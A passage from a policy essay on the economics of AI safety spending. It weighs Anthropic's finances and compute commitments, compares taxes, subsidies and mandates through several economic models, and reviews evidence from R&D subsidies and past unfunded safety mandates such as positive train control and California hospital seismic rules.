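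Anthropic has since raised much more. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Some of that money went to existing shareholders. Before setting the final price, the company expected to receive $84.6 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares to business partners, assuming a price of $74 a share. It probably received more. Anthropic can spend this capital only once, and the investors who provided it expect a return.

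Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases totaling $900.9 billion, far more money than it has. They run until 2045 and are almost all for computing. Of this total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027. If revenue stayed at the October run rate, and the same share went to partners and marketing as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have about $66 billion a year left for computing power and staff. That is less than the amount due, so its sales would have to keep growing or it would have to use some of its cash.

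Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments either depends on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval or falls under contracts that can be ended. Either side can cancel the agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. But the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require Anthropic to make minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips.

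Because these payments for chips are fixed, if a pause reduces sales, the developer's profit falls by almost the full amount of the lost revenue. But a developer can also move some of the chips it has already paid for to safety research without spending more money.

Revenue could also fall. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them could leave at short notice. The price of processing text with AI also fell by 97 percent in less than two years, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

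Anthropic is in a much better financial position than many other developers, though a year earlier it spent more than twice what it earned. A young frontier developer spending at that rate could pay for reports and an audit, but would need its investors' support to give a third of its research computing to safety.

### Paying without falling behind

A company can have enough money for a safety measure and still lose its market by paying for it. With the one-third recommendation, that risk depends on whether the developer takes chips from other research or buys more.

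If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing from 6 percent to a third by reassigning existing chips, the computing power left for other research would fall by 29 percent. Under Gan's square-root rule, Anthropic's progress would slow by about 16 percent, a loss of just under two months of progress each year. This estimate assumes that all other research is capability research and that safety work does nothing to improve the models.

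Losing two months a year matters in this market. Open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Şafak. At that rate, Anthropic could lose the entire lead in just over two years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because developers of open models learn from the leading companies and might slow down if the leaders did.

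Alternatively, Anthropic could keep its other research at full speed and buy enough additional chips to raise safety's share of research computing power to a third. It would need about 41 percent more research computing power, which would cost $4.9 billion a year at the spending rate of the first half of 2026. That is about 6 percent of the October run rate, and the company has the cash. But it would have to find the chips in a market where it already pays extra for short-term supply, and shareholders might well question the decision, since the same chips could have served customers or sped up its other research.

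Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Neither arrangement specifies how much profit the company should give up.

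Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints." Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

Competition is a weak excuse for skipping reports, tests and audits, because a rival gains almost nothing from a $10 million difference in costs. Developers have serious reason to worry about competition when a measure requires a long pause or a third of their research computing, though less reason if the same rule binds all the leading developers.

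## Whether subsidies, taxes or mandates produce more safety

A tax on harm and a subsidy for avoiding it can give a developer the same reason to be careful but lead to different total amounts of harm. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates set out this result for pollution in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975). Suppose a developer's models cause 10 units of harm a year, and the developer cuts this to 6. Under a tax of $1 million per unit, it pays $6 million. Under a subsidy of $1 million for each unit avoided, it receives $4 million. Either way, cutting one more unit is worth $1 million to the developer, so it makes the same cuts. But it is $10 million better off under the subsidy, however much it cuts.

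The gap affects which companies stay in business. In the table, the developer earns $7 million a year before any policy, and cutting the four units of harm costs it $2 million. The mandate requires it to cut its harm to 6 units and involves no payment.

| Policy | Harm if the developer stays | Payment | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 units | None | $7 million |
| Subsidy | 6 units | Receives $4 million | $9 million |
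| Mandate | 6 units | None | $5 million |
| Tax | 6 units | Pays $6 million | Loses $1 million |

If each unit costs the public $1 million, the developer earns $5 million after making the cuts and still causes $6 million of harm. Leaving aside the benefits to its customers, society would be better off if the developer closed, but only the tax gives it a reason to do so.

The subsidy can even increase total harm. Ten such developers would cause 100 units of harm without any policy and 60 with the subsidy. But if the higher profits attract seven more, all 17 would cause 102 units.

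A subsidy worth hundreds of millions of dollars might persuade investors to back another frontier AI developer. A few million would not, because training a model costs far more than that. The government could pay only companies that were operating before it announced the subsidy, but then the subsidy would give newer developers no incentive to make their models safer. An existing developer could also release a larger number of risky models and claim a payment for making each one less risky than it might have been.

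Baumol and Oates's comparison assumes that the government can measure the harm. It cannot measure the harm from catastrophic AI risks, so most proposals target something easier to observe, such as research spending or computing power. A 25 percent research credit subsidizes safety research whether or not the research reduces risk. Economists have therefore built models of how AI developers might respond to these indirect policies.

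### Cheaper computing power in a race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power gets cheaper for developers racing to build a new AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every developer.

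Performance p and safety s depend on computing power as follows:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power a developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productively it uses them. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a high θ means a large safety tax. The variable s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

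When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both one half, the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1), and a price cut leads a developer to use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, and the additional safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, the higher performance divides those odds by four, so overall they fall to 2 to 1, a 67 percent chance. If θ is 0.5, the same price cut raises the chance to 85 percent.

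A developer could respond to a high θ by moving a larger share of its computing power to safety. Competition discourages this, because the developer would then be less likely to win. In the simulations, developers don't move enough to make up for the danger.

Nobody has established the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. But a model that politely refuses bad requests may still be hard to control once it is much more capable. The experiment's result is a reason to be careful with general subsidies for chips and data centers, which also make capability research cheaper. It does not apply in the same way to public computing power reserved for outside safety researchers.

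### Subsidies for one developer

A government could also give the discount on computing power to only one developer. In the model, a small discount can increase the risk because the developer uses it to compete harder. A very large discount reduces the risk because the other developers can no longer keep up, so the favored one can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. The probability of disaster approaches zero as the favored developer's price of computing power approaches zero.

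This result depends on the prize being fixed. A real developer can earn more from a better AI system even if it has no rivals, so it might spend much of the subsidy on performance anyway. The government would also have to choose a company and help it dominate the industry. The model does not include the higher prices or political power that might follow.

Smaller subsidies can reduce safety when they bring competitors closer together. Jensen and colleagues simulate a race in which one developer is twice as productive as the other at performance research, and the government halves the price of computing power for one of them. If safety and performance conflict strongly, helping the less productive developer encourages both to cut corners on safety. Helping the leader is safer, although giving no subsidy is safer still when the conflict is very strong.

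The advice changes if safety and performance hardly conflict and either developer could cause a disaster. The leader's growing advantage would then push the weaker developer to cut corners on safety, so helping the weaker one is better.

In the model, subsidizing the more careful developer improves safety if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views are closer, the subsidy can increase the risk. When the careful developer is instead the one that expects greater harm from a disaster, subsidizing its rival can be safer. The careful developer will often resist cutting corners even when it is behind, while its rival will not, and a comfortable lead gives the rival less reason to rush.

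This is a problem for proposals such as Arbel's charter, which would give advantages to developers that lead on safety. But developers under the charter would have to meet safety standards to get those advantages, while developers in the model can spend a discount however they like. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on contracts that offer cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety.

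Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model for many sets of input values, not by mathematical proof. The number of developers is fixed, so the model cannot be used to test whether a subsidy attracts new ones. They also describe an earlier model by Han and colleagues (2021), in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can suppress useful innovation.

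### When customers keep part of the benefit

Many businesses adapt a large developer's model and sell services based on it, but the race models treat each developer as if it built a finished product alone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider whose business customers compete with one another. These customers could be, for example, travel agencies that use the model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

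The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. A safer model is worth more to the businesses, so the provider can charge more for it but has to share the gain with them.

Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $1.2 million and save ten travel agencies $200,000 each. The total saving is $2 million, so the industry would gain $800,000. If the provider can capture only half of the saving through higher fees, it gets $1 million and does not make the improvement. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the difference, but each negotiates its fee separately.

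The shortfall in safety data can be large. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has to collect four times as much safety data to double its contribution to a customer's safety. Suppose also that its customers still do some safety training themselves. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit.

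Those customers tend to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from competitors. Competition therefore doesn't always reduce safety in this model, unlike in many models of AI races. But it can also lower profits so much that businesses have less reason to invest, so the effect of more competition on safety varies.

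### Fines, audits and subsidies compared

As long as the businesses do some safety training themselves, they aim for a fixed total level of safety and add whatever the provider leaves out. Say the target is 100 units. If the provider contributes 30, the businesses add 70. If an audit then forces the provider to contribute 60, the businesses add only 40 and the total stays at 100. The audit may still save money, because one provider does work that every business would otherwise repeat. But it makes the chatbots safer only if it forces the provider to contribute more than 100 units.

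| Policy | When it increases total safety | Effect on companies' profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fines for accidents | In general | Lower | Enforcement only |
| Minimum standard for businesses' products | When the standard is above the level they would choose | Higher or lower, depending on the standard | Enforcement only |
| Audit that sets a minimum for the provider | When the minimum alone exceeds the businesses' target | Often higher if moderate, lower if strict | Enforcement only |
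| Subsidy to businesses | While they still do their own safety training | Higher | Subsidy |
| Subsidy to the provider | Once businesses have stopped doing their own | Higher | Subsidy |

Fines and subsidies can have the same effect on safety in this model, much as in Baumol and Oates's example. Suppose accidents become half as likely when a business has twice as much safety data. Doubling the cost of each accident through fines then raises the amount of safety data businesses aim for by about 41 percent, as does a subsidy that halves the cost of the data. The fine reduces businesses' profits, which might lead some to stop using AI, while the subsidy increases their profits at taxpayers' expense. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the businesses that benefit.

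Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors, which become steadily less common with more training data. This seriously limits the model's relevance to the costly measures that cause most of the dispute. A travel agency expects to pay for a bad answer from its chatbot but could not pay for a pandemic. The model also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

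### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the same kind of supply chain, with one provider and one business that adapts the provider's AI model and shares the revenue with it. In this setup, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the business can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

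In the simplest version, both companies have the same costs and revenue depends only on safety. Without regulation, and when the companies split the revenue equally, the provider brings the product to a safety level of 0.25 and the business raises it to 0.50. If a regulator requires the business to reach 0.49, final safety falls to that level. The provider can stop working on safety altogether, because it knows that the business will do all the safety work rather than give up the product.

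A drop of 0.01 is small, but the rule also moves all of the work to the business and almost wipes out its profit. A lower standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 gives the provider a reason to stop contributing, so a standard just above 0.375 would cut the product's safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider keeps contributing because a product that only just met the standard would earn too little.

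Regulating both companies gives a much better result. If the provider has to reach 0.50 and the business has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. Each company wanted the other to do more from the start, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so without a law requiring it.

Tsoy's model does not have this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. One important reason is how the business responds when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, the business makes up the whole shortfall even if no law requires it to, so a weak standard changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs the business more than the last, and without a rule the business adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider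 does. A provider that does less therefore risks earning less from a less safe product. A standard removes much of that risk by forcing the business to make up the shortfall.

Which model fits better probably depends on the risk. A travel agency can buy more examples of good answers about canceled bookings at a fairly steady price, as Tsoy assumes. Removing a dangerous ability that the provider built into the model would be much harder for the agency. Laufer similarly writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a company adapting a model cannot easily identify the weaknesses it inherits.

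Laufer defines a "weak" rule there as one set at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois may be weak in this sense, since the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But those laws apply to the developers of the underlying models, while the backfiring effect comes from rules that apply only to the businesses that adapt those models. The result is therefore better used as an argument against replacing the state laws with rules for AI applications alone. It does not help in choosing between taxes, subsidies and mandates, and Laufer says the same about the choice between legal instruments.

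### Requiring a share of computing power

A government could also require a developer to use a certain share of its computing power for safety, instead of using incentives. Gan models such a mandate over an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. In the model, the regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose.

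In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the developer takes a constant share of chips from customers, this loss allows safety's share of computing power to rise from 5 to almost 15 percent, and the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent.

Doing more of the safety work early reduces the probability to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. The developer starts by using more than a third of its computing power for safety and lowers the share to 5 percent by halfway to the final level of capability. This works better because early knowledge reduces every later risk, and because customers lose less at the start, when the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. If the probability without any extra safety work is 25 percent instead of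 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

Taking the chips from capability research as well would lower the 51 percent by less than one percentage point. Whether customers or research should give up the next chip depends on how many chips customers can use once development ends, as described earlier, and on how much customers have already given up, since each further chip they lose hurts them more. In Gan's main case, once customers have lost about 30 percent of their service, taking the next chip from research does less harm, even if customers could later use every chip that research frees.

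These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from assuming that safety research works well. If the research is a quarter as productive, the starting risk is about 98 percent, and devoting a constant share to safety reduces it by only about one percentage point.

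Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether a tax or subsidy would achieve the same result more cheaply than a mandate. In the model, the regulator can also see how the developer uses its chips and enforce the required shares. A real regulator would find this difficult, because the same experiment can make an AI system both safer and more capable.

### Do research subsidies pay for extra research?

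The models assume that a subsidy changes what companies do. Economists have tested this assumption for ordinary research and development, where tax credits and grants have existed for decades. They usually measure the response to a credit as an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1 percent.

*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine wealthy countries that changed their tax rules at different times between 1979 and 1997. A 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1 percent in the short run and almost 10 percent in the long run. Countries may change their tax rules for reasons that also affect research, so it is not certain that the lower cost caused the increase.

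A later British study deals with this problem better. In 2008 the UK raised the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it. These companies were otherwise very similar, so the relief probably caused the difference in their research. The elasticity was about 2.6, and the companies that qualified also obtained more patents.

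The table applies these results to a developer that already spends $400 million a year on safety research and gets a 25 percent credit on all of it. It assumes that the response grows in proportion to the size of the credit.

| Assumed response | Research with the credit | Cost to taxpayers | Extra research | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, nine countries | $410 million | $103 million | $10 million | 2 percent |
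| Long run, nine countries | $500 million | $125 million | $100 million | 20 percent |
| British companies near the size limit | $660 million | $165 million | $260 million | 39 percent |

Even with the strongest response, most of the credit would pay for research that the developer would have done anyway. Taxpayers would still get about $1.60 of extra research for every dollar they spent at the British rate, compared with about 10 cents at the short-run rate for the nine countries.

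Frontier developers probably respond less strongly to a tax credit than the British companies did. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think their estimate was high because many of the companies had trouble raising money. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash does not have this problem. It is short of chips and experienced researchers, and a tax credit does not increase the supply of either.

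### Grants to small and large companies

Studies of grants also find that small or poorly funded companies respond more. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, examined a program in northern Italy that funded companies whose research proposals scored above a cutoff. They compared companies just above and just below it. Small companies increased their investment by roughly the amount of the grant, but larger companies did not increase theirs.

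*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used a similar method to study US Department of Energy grants to small technology companies. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 percent, and also increased its patents and revenue. The money let companies build prototypes, which showed investors that the technology could work. Later grants of about $1 million did not have the same benefits.

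These results favor small grants to outside researchers over large credits for frontier developers. A university group often cannot begin testing an AI model without a grant, while a leading developer can pay for the same test from its existing budget. The evidence is indirect, because university groups are not energy companies and do not need to attract investors. Public research money can still help industry. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated that each additional $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by private companies.

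### What counts as safety research

Economists have also measured how much other spending companies relabel as research. China used to cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending passed a certain share of their sales, so many companies reported spending just above that share. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that 24 percent of the reported research was actually other spending.

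Relabeling could be a bigger problem for a safety credit. Tax officials have long experience deciding what counts as research, but they would also have to decide which AI research counts as safety. Developers do not yet keep accounts that would help officials decide. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool, and that its estimate of safety's share of research computing relied on best-effort labels for one week of work.

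Even with accurate labels, a subsidy for safety research that also improves capabilities could make dangerous models arrive sooner. Gan tests simple rules that a regulator has to choose before knowing how safety research works. A regulator who doesn't know whether safety research also speeds up capability research could choose a rule that leaves the probability of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than the best simple rule would.

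Some of the extra spending may also go into higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages, because the supply of scientists grows slowly. He concluded that the usual estimates might overstate the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50 percent. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce too, so a large credit could push up their pay and draw some away from universities and public agencies. Training more researchers would reduce this problem, but it takes years.

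These studies measured spending, patents, revenue and investment rather than safety, and those are poor indicators of whether the chance of disaster fell. A developer might double its spending on safety research and learn little, or it might publish one inexpensive test that every company adopts.

Funders could still test whether their money leads to additional safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, could follow applicants just above and below the cutoff for its alignment grants, as Howell did, and record which projects went ahead without a grant and whether developers used the results. Its first 60 grants are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison would provide direct evidence about AI safety research, unlike the studies of energy companies and Italian manufacturers.

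## What happened to unfunded safety mandates in other industries

A safety mandate usually binds a whole industry at once, so economists can't make the comparisons they use to study research subsidies. Most of the evidence on mandates therefore comes from following individual ones over many years. Since 1970, American railroads, hospitals, nursing homes and carmakers have all faced expensive safety requirements with little or no public money, and the results have varied widely.

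### Automatic brakes for trains

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth neighborhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later, a federal law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if its engineer misses a signal or drives too fast. The law covered lines with regular passenger service and busy freight lines that carry chlorine or other toxic gases.

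The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator, estimated in 2009 that the equipment would cost more than $10 billion. The estimate later rose to about $14 billion, almost as much as US railroads invest in a year. The FRA expected maintenance to cost another $850 million a year and the safety benefits to be worth $90 million a year. A rule requiring benefits to exceed costs would have blocked the mandate, yet the FRA (2015) called the technology "the single-most important rail safety development in more than a century."

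Freight railroads paid mostly with their own money, and some of their customers expected higher shipping prices as a result. Commuter railroads are mostly public agencies, so they relied on state and local governments, with some federal help. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) puts federal grants and loans at about $3.4 billion, or about a quarter of the $14 billion, although borrowers have to repay the loans.

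The railroads had to install the equipment whether or not they received this money, which arrived slowly. By September 2018, almost ten years after the law passed, federal support had reached only about $2 billion. If Congress had required installation only if it was fully publicly funded, the railroads would still not have had to install anything at that point.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2010) warned that late components and the cost to commuter railroads put the deadline for positive train control at risk. *Positive Train Control* (GAO, 2015) reported that 20 of the 29 railroads interviewed expected to finish one to five years late. Railroads had to combine more than 20 major components, many of which suppliers were still developing. Small railroads had trouble buying equipment because there were few vendors. Railroads also run trains on one another's tracks, so their systems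 had to be compatible, and one large freight railroad had to work out with 260 others whether those railroads needed the equipment.

The FRA could fine a railroad up to $25,000 for deliberately failing to finish installing PTC on a section of track, but the railroads had more leverage than that. The chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, which oversees rail competition, warned that rail customers could face service problems without an extension, according to Railway Age's *GAO report confirms need for PTC deadline extension*. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all of their equipment by then and met several other conditions.

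Only four railroads, all of them commuter lines, finished implementing positive train control by the end of 2018, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020). Many of the slowest railroads were also commuter lines. Fleming told the Senate in *Positive Train Control* (2018) that as many as 19 of the 29 commuter railroads might neither meet the 2018 deadline nor qualify for the usual extension. By mid-2018, freight railroads had working equipment on 93 percent of the locomotives that needed it, compared with 73 percent for passenger railroads. In February 2020, the FRA still considered eight railroads at risk of missing the final deadline, none of them a large freight company.

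This time the FRA had no power to extend the deadline. On December 29, 2020, it announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 required route miles, two days before the final deadline and five years after the original one. Commuter agencies still have to pay to run it. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) found that running the system made up a median of about 4 percent of operating costs at the 17 agencies that could provide an estimate.

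People probably died because of the delay. Fatal accidents in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018 happened on lines where railroads were still installing the system. According to Trains (2021), over about fifty years the National Transportation Safety Board investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which 305 people died.

Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the system has prevented since. Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety*, looked at 10,598 US rail accidents from 2018 to 2022. Train control was in effect in 232 of them, and human error caused a smaller share of those than of the rest. But the comparison doesn't adjust for traffic or track, and many of the other accidents probably happened in rail yards, where trains move slowly and the law doesn't require the system. The Transportation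 Research Board's *Quick-Response Research on Long-Term Strategic Issues* (2025) lists a study of the system's impact that began only in December 2025.

### Hospitals that can survive an earthquake

The 1994 Northridge earthquake damaged 11 hospitals in the Los Angeles area and forced eight to evacuate. California then passed SB 1953, a law that first required hospitals to make sure their buildings would not collapse in an earthquake. By 2030, the buildings must also be able to keep operating after one.

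RAND's 2007 estimate of the cost of California's hospital seismic standards was well above its first, from 2002, and the California HealthCare Foundation (2017) points to a dramatic rise in construction costs. RAND's *Seismic safety upgrades may cost California hospitals billions*, from 2019, estimates that meeting the 2030 standard will cost $34 billion to $143 billion. That range excludes the earlier work to prevent collapse, which hospitals had mostly paid for by then. Government Technology notes that the 2019 study was funded by the California Hospital Association, which wants more time for its members. There appears to be no full account of what hospitals have actually spent.

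The law makes hospitals pay for compliance. The American Hospital Association (2019) reports RAND's finding that one in three California hospitals was already in financial distress, and that complying could raise this to more than half. Hospitals cannot easily pass the cost on to patients, because government insurance programs set their own rates.

The original deadlines for California hospitals to prevent their buildings from collapsing in an earthquake were 2008 and 2013. RAND's *SB1953 and the Challenge of Hospital Seismic Safety in California* predicted that about half of the hospitals would miss them, and the state later gave hospitals until 2020. RAND told legislators in 2020 that most of the buildings hospitals intended to keep using had met the standard by 2018. According to the California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements*, all hospitals would comply by mid-2026.

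Progress on the 2030 standard has been much slower. KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* reports that more than half of the state's 410 hospitals had at least one building that probably could not operate after a major earthquake. In 2024 the legislature unanimously passed a bill to let any hospital apply for more time. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Becker's Hospital Review's *California governor vetoes bill delaying earthquake operational standards* quotes him as saying extensions should go only to hospitals with a demonstrated need and a clear plan. He signed a narrower bill that allows small, rural or financially distressed hospitals up to three more years, according to Building Design+Construction's *Calif. governor signs limited extension to hospital seismic retrofit mandate*.

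Any other hospital that misses the deadline must close only the buildings that don't comply, but The Bond Buyer's *Veto means no relief for hospitals from California earthquake safety deadline* reports that whole hospitals are threatened with closure. The state probably wouldn't enforce closures on a large scale, because they would hurt patients immediately, while the next major earthquake might be decades away.

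The effect on safety also won't be known until such an earthquake happens. Far fewer hospital buildings should collapse than in 1994, but many would probably be unusable when injured people needed them.

### Emergency care for people who cannot pay

In the early 1980s, private hospitals often sent uninsured patients to public ones. The physician Robert Schiff and colleagues followed 467 patients transferred to Cook County Hospital in Chicago and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986. Hospitals transferred 87 percent of the patients because they lacked insurance, and 24 percent were in unstable condition when the first hospital sent them away.

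That year Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA). It requires hospitals that have an emergency department and accept Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to examine anyone who comes in for emergency care. They must then stabilize the patient or arrange a proper transfer, whether or not the patient can pay. Hospitals had only a few months to prepare.

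Congress did not fund the emergency care that EMTALA requires, and there seems to be no official cost estimate from the time. Hospitals reported about $42 billion of uncompensated care in 2020, but this includes treatment outside emergency departments and charity care they would have given without the law. *Hospitals as Insurers of Last Resort* (Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo, 2018) estimates that each additional uninsured person costs hospitals about $800 a year. It also finds that hospitals' profit margins fall when more people are uninsured, so hospitals do not pass all of the cost on to insured patients. Doctors also bear some of the cost. Some hospitals receive extra government payments for treating many poor patients, but these payments don't depend on how much emergency care they provide under EMTALA.

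Most hospitals appear to comply. A study by Sophie Terp and colleagues found that from 2005 to 2014, federal regulators investigated about 9 percent of hospitals a year and cited about 4 percent for violations. Some violations surely go unreported, because investigations usually begin with a complaint. Fines can now exceed $100,000 per violation. Regulators can also exclude a hospital from Medicare, which would ruin most hospitals, but they almost always accept a plan to correct the problem instead.

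Critics blame EMTALA for emergency department closures. Renee Hsia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2011 that the number of hospital emergency departments outside rural areas fell from 2,446 in 1990 to 1,779 in 2009. Departments were more likely to close at hospitals that had low profit margins or treated many poor patients, as one would expect if unpaid care were a cause. But hospitals were also merging and moving treatment to outpatient clinics. The study cannot separate EMTALA's effect from these other pressures, because nearly every hospital was subject to the law and there was no good comparison group.

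A hospital can also end its duty by closing its emergency department. If the law contributed even modestly to closures, it gave some patients a right to hospital treatment but helped close the nearest emergency department for others. No national study appears to have measured the net effect on deaths.

### Nurses in nursing homes

In April 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare required nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day and to keep a registered nurse on site at all times. The agency estimated the cost at $43 billion over ten years and offered $75 million, less than 0.2 percent of that, for a campaign to recruit nurses. The health policy organization KFF calculated that 19 percent of nursing homes already met the full standard.

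Nursing homes would have had to pay for most of the additional staff. Few could have raised their prices enough, because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, covers more than six in ten residents at rates that states set. If states had raised those rates, taxpayers would have paid indirectly. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that delaying the staffing rule would save the federal government about $23 billion over ten years.

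The main deadlines ran from 2026 to 2029, with more time for rural homes, but the requirements never took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck them down in April 2025, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority, and a judge in Iowa did the same in June. In July, Congress barred enforcement through September 2034, and in December the agency repealed the requirements.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had estimated that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. At an average cost of $4.3 billion a year, that comes to about $330,000 per life. US agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the rule looked like a bargain on these figures, even if the estimate of lives saved was several times too high. (It depended on nursing homes finding staff who were already scarce, and many residents have only a short time to live.)

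Train control, by contrast, cost many times its expected benefits, but the railroads still installed it. In these two cases, the balance of costs and benefits did not determine which mandate survived.

### Cleaner cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust of new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same share a year later. No car on sale at the time could do this. General Motors warned that it might have to stop production, and Ford made a similar claim.

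The equipment cost a few hundred dollars per car in the mid-1970s, when a new car sold for about $5,000. Estimates vary, partly because some include effects on fuel use and maintenance. Carmakers paid for the engineering, and buyers paid for much of the equipment through higher prices.

The government delayed the standards several times. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a year's delay in 1973, after a court questioned its earlier refusal. In 1977, Congress relaxed the standards to avoid a shutdown, as carmakers were about to start building models that did not meet them. New cars broadly met the original limits on unburned fuel and carbon monoxide by about 1981, some six years late. They did not meet the original limit on nitrogen oxides until the mid-1990s.

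When the agency delayed the 1975 standards, it set weaker interim limits, but most new cars still needed a catalytic converter to meet them. The converter turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Honda had already shown that another engine design could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, which weakened the argument that they were impossible to meet.

The EPA says new cars are about 99 percent cleaner for common pollutants than 1970 models, partly because later standards were stricter. In 1997 it estimated that the whole Clean Air Act had produced about $22 trillion in benefits from 1970 to 1990, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. That estimate covers factories and power plants as well as cars, and much of the benefit comes from removing lead from gasoline. The car standards helped drive that removal because lead ruins catalytic converters.

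### The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act

State and local governments complained for years that Congress gave them expensive duties without the money to carry them out, and in 1995 Congress responded with the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. The act mainly requires the federal government to estimate what unfunded mandates cost, and does not forbid them.

The Congressional Budget Office must tell lawmakers whether a bill approved by a committee would impose costs above a threshold in any of its first five years. The thresholds, which rise with inflation, were $100 million a year for mandates on state and local governments and $200 million for mandates on private firms in 2024. If a bill exceeds the threshold for governments without funding the mandate, any member can object to its consideration, but a majority of the House can vote to proceed anyway. Members can't raise this objection to an expensive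 mandate on private firms, which requires only a cost estimate.

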